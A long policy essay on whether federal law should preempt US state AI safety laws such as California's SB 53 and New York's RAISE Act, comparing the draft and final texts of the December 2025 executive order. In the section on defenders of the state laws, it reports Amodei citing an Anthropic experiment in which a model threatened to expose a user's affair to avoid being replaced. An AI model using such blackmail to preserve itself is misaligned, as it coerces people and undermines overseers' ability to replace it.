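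The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) invests in start-ups, and most of its objections were on their behalf. In a letter to Senator Scott Wiener, SB 1047's sponsor, a16z (2024) warned of lost investment and "arbitrary obstacles" for a competitive industry. In a16z's *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha*, Midha, then a partner at the firm, said he feared that the bill would become a precedent for other states. A year later, in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) turned this concern into a constitutional argument for the firm. They wrote that Congress should govern the national market for AI and that states should police harmful uses within their borders. They said that some bills proposed in California and New York went too far.

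Leading the Future, a political fund that a16z backs, used the patchwork charge against New York's RAISE Act, a catastrophic-risk law, while campaigning against Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored it. TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores* quotes the fund's leaders calling the act a "clear example of the patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would help China win.

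SB 53 attracted a milder response. On the day Newsom signed it, NetChoice sent him *One Big Beautiful Veto Request* (Lilly, 2025), which asked him to veto five other bills, including one on children's use of chatbots and one on automated management of workers. NetChoice may still have opposed SB 53, but it evidently did not count the law among the session's worst bills. Collin McCune, who leads government affairs at a16z, did criticise the law, warning that it could squeeze out start-ups, according to Project Liberty's *From veto to victory* (2025). Even in November, Frazier and Thierer's *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision* attacked California's new rules on pricing, employment and chatbots without naming SB 53, and used Colorado's law as its main example of a harmful state law.

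Thierer had nonetheless been explicit about frontier models. In April 2025, five weeks before the House text appeared, Thierer (2025), in *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, proposed such a moratorium to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, told a House subcommittee which state laws Congress should preempt if it chose to target particular kinds instead of imposing a moratorium. State regulation of frontier models and the laboratories that build them came first on his list, ahead of rules on algorithmic discrimination.

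His two main reasons were that one state's rules for frontier models would affect the whole country, at a cost that outweighed any local benefit, and that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence that federal officials can use to judge AI safety. Thierer supported the first point with a 1997 article about the internet by Dan Burk in the Cato Institute's *Cato Journal*. Burk argued that states can't serve as laboratories for different policies, as supporters of federalism like to describe them, if online businesses everywhere have to follow the strictest state's rules, because no other state can then try lighter ones.

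Thierer treated the risks of frontier models as real. He wanted the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation to oversee the models' safety and security, and suggested that Congress could give them more authority and money to do it. He was also open to new federal transparency requirements, the approach that SB 53 takes at the state level.

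## The White House case and the two texts of its order

Much of the White House's public case against state AI laws came from David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan. Sacks, a venture capitalist, joined the administration in January 2025 as special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and the press called him the "AI czar". Krishnan, a senior adviser on AI, had worked at Andreessen Horowitz, the firm that opposed SB 1047. Krishnan was instrumental in writing the December order, according to The American Conservative's *Senior AI Advisor to Leave Trump Administration*. Both men left their posts in the first half of 2026, though Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) describes Sacks as still influential from outside.

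Sacks and the White House made much the same argument as Cruz. Unlike Cruz, Sacks discussed SB 53 directly, and the White House attacked it in a draft of the executive order. The order Trump signed three weeks later did not mention SB 53.

### One national rulebook

Sacks set out his case in a long post on X on 8 December, three days before the signing. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative group that campaigns against online censorship, quotes much of it. He argued that a company can develop a model in one state, train it in a second, run it in a third and deliver it over national telecommunications networks. He called this "clearly interstate commerce", which he said the framers of the Constitution meant the federal government to regulate. He also denied that the administration was seeking another "AI moratorium" and said it wanted a single standard.

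The commerce argument is about which level of government should act, so it supports a strict federal safety law as much as a weak one. The White House wanted a "minimally burdensome" standard, which needs a separate justification. For that, Sacks, like Cruz, cited the race with China.

On an episode of the All-In podcast that autumn, he was more specific about the burden of state laws. In MeriTalk's paraphrase, he said that SB 53 was not bad by itself, but that trouble would come when each state had its own reporting requirements and start-ups had to track all the different reports and deadlines. He thought the result might be worse than in Europe, where governments had at least tried to agree on one authority. "We're gonna have 50," he said. "They're gonna have one."

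This objection is more careful than Cruz's because it makes the burden of SB 53 depend on what other states do. Each new state law adds work if its rules differ, but a company can send much the same documents to every state that copies California. In the week of the signing, Governor Hochul proposed replacing the RAISE Act with text nearly identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025).

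Sacks also objected to one state making policy for the others. In his December post he wrote that "Blue States like California have the most market power and nexus to AI development", so their rules would outweigh anything Republican states passed. Krishnan had made a similar complaint about California at the Politico summit in September.

Trump put the argument more simply when he wrote on social media that week, "There must be only One Rulebook," in a post quoted in National Law Review's *Executive Overreach or Innovation Savior?* (2025). He also called many of the states "bad actors". Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*, reports that Trump said at the signing ceremony that companies could not be expected to get "50 different approvals from 50 different states". But neither SB 53 nor the Colorado AI Act requires a company to get a state's approval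 before it releases a model.

The officials' figures also varied. At the ceremony, Sacks said that over 1,000 AI bills were going through state legislatures, that over 100 had already passed, and that a quarter were in California, New York and Illinois. Hendrix describes the claim about 1,000 bills as "much repeated but disputed". The next day, Krishnan told CNBC that companies faced over 1,000 state regulations already in place, according to New India Abroad's *White House will work with Congress on single framework for AI*. That is about ten times the number Sacks said had passed. Even the lower number includes AI laws of every kind, so it is a poor measure of laws on catastrophic risk.

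### "Woke AI"

Sacks saw a nearer danger in what he called "woke AI". On the podcast, he argued that Colorado's rules on algorithmic discrimination would lead developers to build "a new DEI layer" into their models, to prevent answers that might have a disparate impact on protected groups. He said he saw no other way for them to comply. In his December post, he said California and Illinois were also trying to penalise algorithmic discrimination. "This type of ideological meddling is how we ended up with 'black George Washington,'" he wrote, referring to a version of Google's Gemini that depicted historical figures as ethnically diverse.

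This argument gave Republicans who normally defend states' rights a reason to support preemption. Sacks accepted that protecting conservatives from biased AI was a worthy goal for Republican states, but said their laws would have limited effect while companies had to satisfy the larger Democratic states. He said on the podcast that the moratorium had lost Republican support because the party did not want to seem to be helping "Big Tech", which he accused of censoring Republicans during the COVID-19 pandemic. He expected more Republicans to support preemption once they saw what the "blue states" were doing. A warning about political bias was probably more persuasive to these Republicans than a complaint about safety reports.

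His evidence was weaker than it seemed. Google released the Gemini feature in early 2024, before Colorado enacted its law, so the episode shows that a company can do this without a state requiring it. The Colorado law had not yet taken effect, so the "DEI layer" was a prediction. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, an analysis for the research group LawAI, calls the Colorado statute "a pretty bad law" but doubts that it requires false answers. It covers only *unlawful* differential treatment or impact, so on Bullock's reading it could require an untruthful output only if some other valid law already did.

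The charge has no real bearing on SB 53, so someone who agreed with Sacks about Colorado's law would need a different reason to oppose California's.

### Fear as a lobbying strategy

Sacks gave such a reason on 14 October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. In a post on X, he accused Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, also quotes his claim that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

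Sacks was responding to Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, who had shared his essay "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". In it, Clark described being "deeply afraid" of AI's trajectory (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas.

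Five weeks later, the draft order used very similar language, attributing state AI laws to "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy" who were "responsible for inciting these laws". The word "sophisticated" and the phrase "regulatory capture strategy" come from the October post, and "fear-based" replaces the post's "fear-mongering".

The draft blamed "proponents" without naming Anthropic, which Sacks's post had named. It was more specific about the laws, since "these laws" appears to mean the two it had just discussed, SB 53 and the Colorado AI Act, while Sacks had written of a "frenzy" in the states generally. The accusation makes little sense for the Colorado act, because a legislator could support a law against discrimination without fearing an AI catastrophe.

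The overlap suggests, but does not prove, that Sacks or somebody familiar with his post wrote the passage. Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025) reports that Sacks had a part in most of the agency work that the draft required, but that describes his role in carrying out the order, not in writing it.

Sacks had also offered a more ordinary explanation for state laws on the podcast, where he said that everyone seemed "motivated by the imperative to do something on AI" but that nobody was sure what to do. Both explanations could be true, since a company can exploit a mood it did not create. But the more legislators already wanted to act, the less of the "frenzy" Anthropic could have caused.

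Krishnan made a related complaint about Europe. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that tracks corporate influence on government, quotes him as saying that the European Union should be "less focused on governance and less focused on doomerism". Here he criticized doomerism without accusing anyone of acting in bad faith.

### What changed between the draft and the final order

The draft order leaked on 19 November, and Transformer published the full text. A White House official told Axios that discussion of possible executive orders was "speculation" until the White House announced one. In *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*, Hendrix (2025) quotes the passage on regulatory capture and calls the draft "as much a political screed as a policy document". Trump signed the final version on 11 December, after Congress had again declined to preempt state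 AI laws, this time by leaving preemption out of the annual defence bill. The text below is from the Federal Register (2025), the government's official journal.

| Subject | Draft order, 19 November | Final order, 11 December |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy" | "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence" |
| Number of state bills | "over 1,000 AI bills" | No figure |
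| SB 53 | "complex and burdensome", with its premise a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk | No mention |
| Colorado AI Act | May force models to "embed DEI in their programming" and give false results | May force models to give false results; an example of "ideological bias" |
| People behind the laws | Proponents of "a fear-based regulatory capture strategy" | No mention |
| Patchwork | Forces compliance with "the lowest common denominator" | Makes compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups" |
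| Effect on other states | "The most restrictive states" dictate national policy | Some state laws "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders" |
| Aims for a federal law, besides a light national standard | None | Protect children and communities, respect copyright, prevent censorship |
| Laws the Justice Department should challenge (section 3) | State AI laws it considers unlawful | The same, but only if they conflict with the policy in section 2 |
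| Laws the Commerce Department should list (section 4) | Those that conflict with the policy in section 1 | "Onerous" laws that conflict with the policy in section 2 |
| Compelled disclosures (section 4) | Commerce must identify those that would violate the Constitution | Identical |
| Federal reporting standard (section 6) | The communications regulator must consider one | Identical |
| State laws that the proposal to Congress must spare (section 8) | None | Child safety, data centres and computing infrastructure, states' own use of AI, and "other topics as shall be determined" |

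In the draft, the White House made a different complaint about each law it named. It dismissed the danger SB 53 addresses as speculative and said the Colorado AI Act distorted the truth. The final order kept only the complaint about Colorado's law. Bullock concluded that the edit had reduced the chance of the administration targeting SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable".

The draft's description of SB 53 was not very accurate. It criticized "subjective safety standards" that hinder AI development, but SB 53 lets developers write their own standards. The criticism better fits the "unreasonable risk" tests in SB 1047 and in the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed. The draft also called SB 53 burdensome, which is hard to reconcile with Sacks's reported view that the law was not bad by itself.

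The final order states the patchwork argument more clearly than the draft did. The draft combined it with a complaint about strict states, warning of a patchwork that forces companies down to "the lowest common denominator", presumably the strictest rules. The final order says separately that 50 regimes make compliance harder, and it replaces the complaint about strict states with the legal claim that some state laws regulate beyond state borders.

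The final order gives no example of such a law. SB 53 is an obvious candidate, since a developer that changes how it manages a model's risks to satisfy California will usually be changing the model that people use in Ohio too. But many state rules for products sold nationwide also have effects in other states, and the order does not explain when such influence becomes "impermissible".

A less conspicuous edit changed how the Commerce Department decides which state laws to list. The draft required it to identify laws that conflicted with the policy in section 1, which contained the attack on SB 53, so officials would have found it difficult to leave that law out. The final order instead refers them to section 2, a single sentence about sustaining American dominance in AI through a "minimally burdensome national policy framework". They must also find a law "onerous" before listing it, and they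 may identify state laws that promote innovation.

Other edits affected who would carry out the order. The final version required federal agencies to consult Sacks when deciding whether they could attach conditions about AI laws to their grants. The draft had assigned him to write the proposal to Congress with the head of the White House's legislative affairs office, but the final version replaced that official with Kratsios, the president's science adviser.

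### How the final order can still reach SB 53

SB 53 mostly requires disclosure or reporting, and the clauses that most clearly threaten it are the same in both versions of the order. Section 4 requires the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may compel AI developers "to disclose or report information" in a way that would violate the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution.

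The clause applies only where the disclosure would be unconstitutional, but officials make that judgement first, without having to wait for a court ruling. They could also draw on NetChoice's complaint to Hochul that the RAISE Act would compel speech. If Commerce accepted that reasoning, it could list SB 53 without taking a position on whether AI might cause a catastrophe.

A state with a law on the list could lose money. Section 5 makes such states ineligible, as far as federal law allows, for the part of their BEAD allocation not planned for building networks. Bullock cites an estimate that these funds total more than $21 billion nationwide. The order also tells agencies to consider withholding other discretionary grants. This threat is probably weakest against the states with catastrophic-risk laws. Bullock quotes Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who observed during the fight over the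 moratorium that California and New York could afford to refuse the money, while smaller conservative states with large rural populations needed it.

Section 6 targets the same kind of law. Within 90 days of Commerce publishing its list, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must start a proceeding on whether to adopt a "Federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that would preempt conflicting state laws. Bullock thinks those laws probably include SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

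The FCC would need authority from Congress to do this, and it probably has none. The Communications Act allows the agency to regulate telecommunications services, and AI is not one. Bullock cites Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption, who nonetheless described stretching the act to cover state AI laws as "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

If the FCC did have the authority, the result might not be bad for supporters of SB 53. California's law already allows the state to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting standard, so a strong federal rule could keep most of the law's content, though a weak one could remove the state's requirements and replace them with little. The order does not specify what companies would have to report. Oddly, the draft dismissed California's reason for requiring safety disclosures as speculative, then proposed that a federal agency consider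 disclosure rules of its own.

The Justice Department could also sue under section 3, whether or not Commerce had listed the law. One ground in the order is that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts have inferred from this a limit on what states can do even when Congress has not acted, known as the dormant commerce clause.

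Bullock expects a challenge of this kind to fail against state laws on frontier AI safety. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that state laws generally survive unless they purposely discriminate against businesses from other states, which these laws do not do. Advocates of preemption prefer an older case, *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which allows a court to strike down a law that treats everyone alike if the burden on commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits".

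Although the White House removed the description of the danger as speculative from its order, the government's lawyers could still make that argument in court under the *Pike* test. If an AI catastrophe is very unlikely, or if publishing safety plans would do little to prevent one, the local benefit of SB 53 is small and even a modest burden could look excessive. Andreessen Horowitz had similarly argued that state proposals such as the RAISE Act were unlikely to bring substantial safety benefits. Bullock answers that elected legislators should weigh costs against benefits, and that the court in *Pike* itself recognised a long tradition of local safety regulation.

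The exemptions in section 8 offer SB 53 no clear protection. They do not mention catastrophic risk, though the administration could add it under "other topics". They also apply only to the proposal that Sacks and Kratsios had to write for Congress. Bullock points out that nothing in section 8 limits the Justice Department's lawsuits or the conditions on grants. Pfefferkorn (2025) reads the child-safety exemption more broadly, as an apparent instruction to the executive branch to leave state laws on AI-generated child sexual abuse material alone. Sacks encouraged that reading when he said at the signing that the administration would not push back on "kids safety", but states with catastrophic-risk laws had no similar informal assurance.

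California thought its law was at risk. On the day of the signing, the Office of the Governor of California published *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025), which listed state laws it said the order threatened, including those on frontier models and "the risks of catastrophic harms". The office had not raised that subject when it answered Cruz in September.

In a television interview on 12 December (Insurance Journal, 2025), Sacks said the lawsuits were meant for the most burdensome state laws and called Colorado's "probably the most excessive". He was unsure whether the administration would challenge California or New York.

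### Why the wording changed

The reason for removing the passages on SB 53 and regulatory capture is unknown, but there is better evidence about the exemptions. Nguyen's *The far right is mobilizing against Trump AI czar David Sacks* describes a campaign in early December to stop or soften the order. Policy experts, lawyers and political operatives, including some who favoured preemption, used their White House contacts to warn that such an aggressive order would be "political suicide". Two people familiar with the White House told Nguyen that its chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was the person most likely to talk Trump out of signing.

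Conservative activists also pressed for changes. Mike Davis of the Article III Project opposed preemption without safeguards. He said technology companies had come to accept that a federal law must address the "four Cs" of children, conservatives, communities and creators, according to South Shore Press' *AI Rules Must Cover the Four Cs*. The aims that the White House added to the final order closely match that list, with censorship in place of conservatives and copyright in place of creators. The law firm Mintz (2025) read the exemptions as an attempt to "neuter opposition".

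How much the activists achieved is unclear. Axios reported that populist Trump supporters took two drafts of their own to the White House in the week of the signing but failed to shape the order. The order also kept much of what Nguyen's sources disliked, including the plan to sue states and Sacks's large role. None of these accounts mentions a request to remove the attack on SB 53, and catastrophic risk is not one of the four Cs.

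The White House may have removed the passage because it contradicted the administration's own policy. Bullock notes that the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July, seemed to take catastrophic risks "quite seriously", so dismissing them in an executive order would have been a significant change of course. But Bullock does not claim that this was the reason for the removal.

Alternatively, the text may have followed a change in Sacks's own emphasis. The draft echoed his October post about fear-mongering. The final order refers to "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", a phrase Sacks had used in his 8 December post, where he also promised to leave child safety and local AI infrastructure to the states. This fits the theory that Sacks shaped both versions, but does not explain why he or anyone else dropped the earlier argument.

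Sacks does not seem to have changed his mind. He repeated the figure of 1,000 bills at the signing ceremony, although the order no longer included it. *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* (Bove, 2026) reports that six weeks later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he warned that a "fit of pessimism" and 1,200 state AI laws could cause the United States to lose its lead.

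## The case against preemption, and the case for preemption with federal safety rules

Opponents of preemption answered calls for a single national standard by pointing out that none existed and that Congress seemed unlikely to write one soon. They argued that if the federal government stopped California and New York from enforcing their catastrophic-risk laws, no American law would address those risks.

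### Defenders of the catastrophic-risk laws

The RAISE Act's sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, objected to the moratorium the day after its first text appeared. In *Federal Proposal to Block State AI Regulation is Deeply Irresponsible*, Gounardes and Bores (2025) warned of a "10-year regulatory vacuum" and argued that AI changes too quickly for anyone to declare it safe and then leave it alone for a decade. Their argument doesn't depend on the models of 2025 being dangerous, because the ban would also have covered whatever companies built in 2034.

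Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar case in The New York Times on 5 June. The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* quotes him calling the motives for the moratorium "understandable", since inconsistent state laws could burden companies and weaken the United States against China. But he thought AI might change the world fundamentally within two years, so a ten-year moratorium was "far too blunt an instrument". Without a federal plan, he wrote, the country would get "the worst of both worlds". To show that the risks were real, he described an experiment in which Anthropic's newest model threatened to reveal a user's affair when faced with replacement.

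Amodei did not oppose preemption in principle. He wanted a federal standard that would require developers to publish how they test their models and what they do about the risks they find. In the meantime, states could pass similarly narrow laws, which the federal standard could later supersede. He objected to the moratorium because states would lose their powers before Congress had agreed on anything. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI* (Leath, 2026) reports that a year later he went beyond transparency and proposed letting the government block the deployment of unsafe systems "in a narrow way".

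Route Fifty's *California senator dings 'ham handed' approach to AI preemption* (2026) reports that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, said in a speech in Washington that it was "absurd" for Congress to do nothing about AI and also forbid the states to act. He noted that Congress had also failed to pass a privacy law, net neutrality rules or protections for children on social media. That record gave states reason to doubt any promise that Congress would pass an AI law once they had stood aside.

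This argument shows that preemption would leave a gap, but not that the state laws are worth having. Some critics of SB 1047 thought a bad law would be worse than none. Bores tried to answer them in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, an article he wrote while the bill awaited Hochul's signature. If one company spends six months testing a model and a rival spends only three, the rival launches first and takes its customers. The first company will then cut its testing to three months, and both may go on cutting. In Bores's view, no company wants to cause harm, but competition puts careful ones at a disadvantage unless the law sets a minimum standard for all of them. He compared the bill to New York's cybersecurity rules of 2017 and 2019, which had not driven Wall Street out of the state.

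Bores was defending the RAISE Act as the legislature had passed it. Under the amended law, as under SB 53, a company can still shorten its testing to keep up with a rival if it is honest about what it does. Wiener thinks publicity will put some pressure on companies not to do this. He rejected the complaint that SB 53 lets companies "grade their own homework", because experts and the public can read the companies' frameworks and say which are poor.

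These legislators sometimes put other harms ahead of catastrophic risk when they argued against preemption. On 20 May 2025 Wiener, who was then working on SB 53, and more than 30 other California legislators of both parties wrote to congressional leaders. In its summary of the letter, *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California's Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2025) lists four harms that states needed to address: AI-generated child sexual abuse material, faked nude images of schoolchildren, chatbots that form inappropriate relationships with children, and algorithms that show young people violent pornography. In his Washington speech, Wiener again used sexual deepfakes as his example of what the moratorium would have protected, though he doubted that it was meant to block laws against them.

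The legislators also conceded "the undesirability of a 'patchwork'" and said they would support targeted federal regulation of high-risk AI. Their constitutional objection was that Congress cannot order states not to legislate, as the Supreme Court held in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018). Congress can still override state law by regulating private companies or by giving them a federal right to act free of state rules. The House moratorium did not regulate companies, so lawyers defending it would probably have had to argue that it gave them such a right.

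By December, after SB 53 had been signed, its defenders mentioned it more readily. Government Technology's *Lawmakers Threaten Legal Fight Over AI Executive Order* quotes a letter in which Wiener and 19 colleagues listed "accountability for developers of frontier AI models" among California's achievements, after disclosure rules and protections for children. Wiener promised to fight Trump's order in court if the administration tried to enforce it.

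### Bullock's argument from history

Charlie Bullock of LawAI has made the most detailed case against broad preemption. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) argues that the United States has never settled in advance which level of government should regulate an important new technology. Cities, for example, were the first to regulate electric power. States began to take over in 1907, and in 1935 Congress took charge of interstate transmission and wholesale sales, leaving retail sales to the states.

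Supporters of the moratorium could cite the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, in which Congress reduced federal regulation and stopped the states from adding their own. Bullock accepts that deregulating this way can be good policy. But the act covered only airlines' "rates, routes, or services", which Congress understood well after decades of regulation. It left alone state laws on airport zoning, lost luggage and much else. The moratorium would have covered almost any law aimed at AI, when nobody knew what laws AI would require.

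Bullock also answers those who promised a federal framework later. Members of Congress who want to stop state regulation have a reason to bargain with members who want safety rules, but they lose that reason once preemption passes. State laws also provide evidence about what works. Before the Colorado AI Act had taken effect, it persuaded many people that Congress should step in.

He proposes that Congress preempt only the state rules it replaces with federal ones. If it required frontier developers to publish safety information and protected their whistleblowers, it could override the corresponding parts of SB 53 but not state laws on self-driving cars. He also suggests that preemption should expire after about two years.

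Bullock admits that early state rules can be hard to undo, and that a polarised Congress may struggle to pass a series of narrow laws. His historical examples are also less reassuring because AI is developing so quickly. Governments took half a century to divide up the regulation of electricity, while Amodei expected AI to transform the world in two years. Bullock argues that any ban on state laws should be short because AI is moving so fast, but that speed also leaves little time to learn from trial and error.

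He writes that the federal government would be the main regulator of frontier AI "in an ideal world", since developing these models is largely a matter of interstate commerce. He defends the state laws because Congress has not acted.

### The dispute over imperfect bills

Some of the sharpest criticism of the state bills came from writers who agreed that AI could cause a catastrophe. One was Kevin Frazier, a law professor who worked with Adam Thierer on the case for preemption. Nine days before New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, Frazier (2025) published *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act*, in which he said that the bill "rightfully" aimed to reduce the odds of catastrophe but would do it poorly.

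Frazier objected mainly to the bill's standards. A developer would have needed a protocol that "appropriately" reduced the risk of critical harm, and could not have released a model that posed an "unreasonable" risk of it. Researchers had not agreed on which precautions work, so judges with little training in AI would have been the first to decide what these words required, and later courts might have followed their mistakes. He also doubted that the attorney general had enough expert staff. An overstretched office might sue the smallest companies, which have the weakest legal teams, while the largest treated a $10 million fine as a cost of doing business. If several states copied the bill, their courts might interpret the same words differently. Frazier concluded that the federal government should regulate instead.

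Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, replied two weeks later in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (Salib, 2025). He complained that writers he admired kept warning of AI disasters and calling for targeted laws, but then opposed each one that appeared. Besides Frazier, he named Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein, who had criticised SB 1047. Salib was himself wary of regulation and considered most proposed AI laws badly written and misguided.

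He answered that many of their objections would rule out any law. Every statute contains vague terms, every regulator is short of money, and every fine hurts a small company more than a large one. He thought SB 1047 and the RAISE Act were better than most bills on these points, because both applied only to the biggest spenders on computing and let companies choose their own precautions. A flexible standard might even be an advantage when nobody yet knows which precautions are best.

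Salib also argued that the first state law on catastrophic risk could not conflict with other state laws on the subject, because none existed. Congress could preempt conflicting laws if they appeared later. He said that anyone who rejected a state bill in favour of federal action should be able to describe a better law and give some reason to expect it from Congress. He saw no such reason, given the Trump administration's hostility to AI safety rules.

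Salib was less persuasive about enforcement. A federal agency with more experts would reduce the problem Frazier raised, so the objection did not apply equally to every law. Salib conceded that a federal version of the RAISE Act might be better. Opposition to the state bills also had better results than Salib feared, at least for people who wanted clearer and lighter rules. California passed SB 53 a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and New York dropped the "unreasonable risk" test that had troubled Frazier. But state legislatures made these improvements, and the moratorium that Frazier and Ball supported would have prevented both states from enforcing the improved laws.

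Ball came closest to passing Salib's test, though he was not replying to Salib. He had never opposed all safety rules. On a Lawfare podcast in 2024, he said that transparency about safety plans was "just a good idea in general" and gave SB 1047 credit for it. The same year, according to the newsletter From the New World, he helped write a federal bill to preempt state laws like SB 1047.

In October 2025, after a period working for the Trump administration, Ball published a full alternative. He wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* that there was enough real-world evidence to believe frontier models could give meaningful help with cyberattacks and synthetic biology. The risk therefore justified "modest policy action". His proposal would have required two kinds of disclosure:

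- Developers that spend heavily on AI research would publish how they test for and reduce the most serious risks.
- Developers of widely used language models would publish a "model specification", a document that sets out how the model should behave and any political or other constraints they have placed on it.

In return, for three years, states could not have passed new laws that imposed rules on AI developers about pricing algorithms, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health. Ball based the first disclosure rule on SB 53, so the federal government would have adopted California's approach, and other states would have lost the power to copy it.

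The preamble to Ball's (2025) draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, combines two views that Cruz and the White House tended to keep apart. Ball wrote that the purpose was to avoid "a patchwork of precautionary AI regulations", but also that ungoverned AI could "amplify error, recklessness, or malice at digital speed". He agreed that state laws were creating a patchwork but rejected the charge that the harms they addressed were speculative.

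Ball had described the law he wanted in statutory language, which met the first half of Salib's test. He could not meet the second half, and he admitted that his doubts about the political prospects of preemption had "only grown" since he left government.

### Conservatives against the moratorium

Republicans who opposed the moratorium were usually worried about other dangers. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) quotes Senator Marsha Blackburn's speech before the vote to remove the moratorium. She said it was frustrating that Congress had been unable to legislate on online privacy and deepfakes, and pointed out that the states had done so. "They're the ones that are protecting children in the virtual space," she said, adding that they were also protecting entertainers, broadcasters, podcasters and authors.

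This is Wiener's argument about Congress's record, applied to different harms. Blackburn also had existing laws in mind, including Tennessee's protection for musicians. She abandoned her compromise with Cruz because of "problems with the language". Critics had noticed that even exempted laws would still be at risk if they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas led a majority of Republican governors in a letter against the measure, and afterwards praised Blackburn for defending states' rights. The Markup (2025) quotes her celebrating: "This is how you take on big tech!" An opinion article for Fox News warned that the House text defined "automated decision systems" so broadly that the term might cover TikTok's feed, which could have blocked laws in at least 12 states that require age checks or parental consent for social media.

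After Trump signed the December order, Republican governors continued with such plans. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida was preparing an "AI Bill of Rights" with parental controls and protections for consumers and their data, according to Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* (2025).

Catastrophic risk hardly appears in these objections. San Jose Inside's *California AI Rules Safe after Senate Strips Moratorium from Budget Bill* summarises the Republican dissenters' concerns as deepfakes, jobs and states' rights. Americans for Responsible Innovation is an advocacy group that takes catastrophic risk seriously, but its assessment of what the moratorium would affect, *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025), concentrated on five other areas: consumer protection, government use of AI, children's safety online, transparency and accountability, and harms from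 generated content.

This is partly because, as with Cantwell's list, no state had yet enacted a catastrophic-risk law. The other harms also had victims who could speak to Congress. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who blames a chatbot for her teenage son's suicide, wrote that the moratorium would let companies market dangerous products "with impunity".

The conservative case against preemption is strongest for harms that a state can plausibly treat as local. Tennessee has good reason to protect its musicians, and Florida its schoolchildren, without waiting for other states to agree. Local control is a weaker argument for SB 53 because an AI-assisted epidemic would not stay in one state, though protecting residents' lives is still a traditional job of state government.

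Supporters of preemption could also satisfy many of these critics and still preempt the catastrophic-risk laws. Neither Cruz's compromise with Blackburn nor the list of exemptions in Trump's order mentioned laws like SB 53. But some conservatives would not accept any such bargain. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called federal preemption a "non-starter" in June 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

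### The case for a federal safety standard

A model trained in California can reach users in every state on the day of its release, and misuse could cause harm anywhere. This gives people who take catastrophic risk seriously a reason to favour federal rules that is separate from reducing companies' paperwork. In his testimony to the House in September 2025, Thierer stressed the expertise and intelligence that only federal officials have. At the same hearing, Frazier cited threats to national security as a reason to treat frontier models as a federal matter.

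The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, agreed that AI model development was the strongest case for federal regulation, and suggested that Congress start with national security. But it thought that preempting every kind of state AI law was probably unnecessary. It noted that few states were even debating rules for developers, and that most of the proposed rules required only transparency. It also saw some value in letting states experiment with transparency rules for now.

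Those who want a federal safety standard disagree about how strong it should be. Wiener said in Washington that SB 53 would make a "good national standard", though not the only one. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, Americans for Responsible Innovation called the law a good first step but found four things missing:

- *Verification.* Nobody regularly checks whether companies keep their commitments, so California must rely on whistleblowers, journalists and the attorney general's suspicions.
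- *Standards.* A company could write that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risk because it thinks the risk unimportant, and it can drop a commitment by publishing a new policy.
- *Updating.* California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can repair an outdated law. Congress may take years, so a federal agency would need the power to change who is covered and what they must report.
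- *Emergency powers.* A company that discovers a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use has no duty under SB 53 to reduce it.

The point about updating explains how someone can support SB 53 in California but oppose the same text as federal law. A weak state law leaves other states free to try something stronger, but a weak federal law that preempts them could remain the strictest rule in the country for years. The group preferred the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature had passed, which banned releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk.

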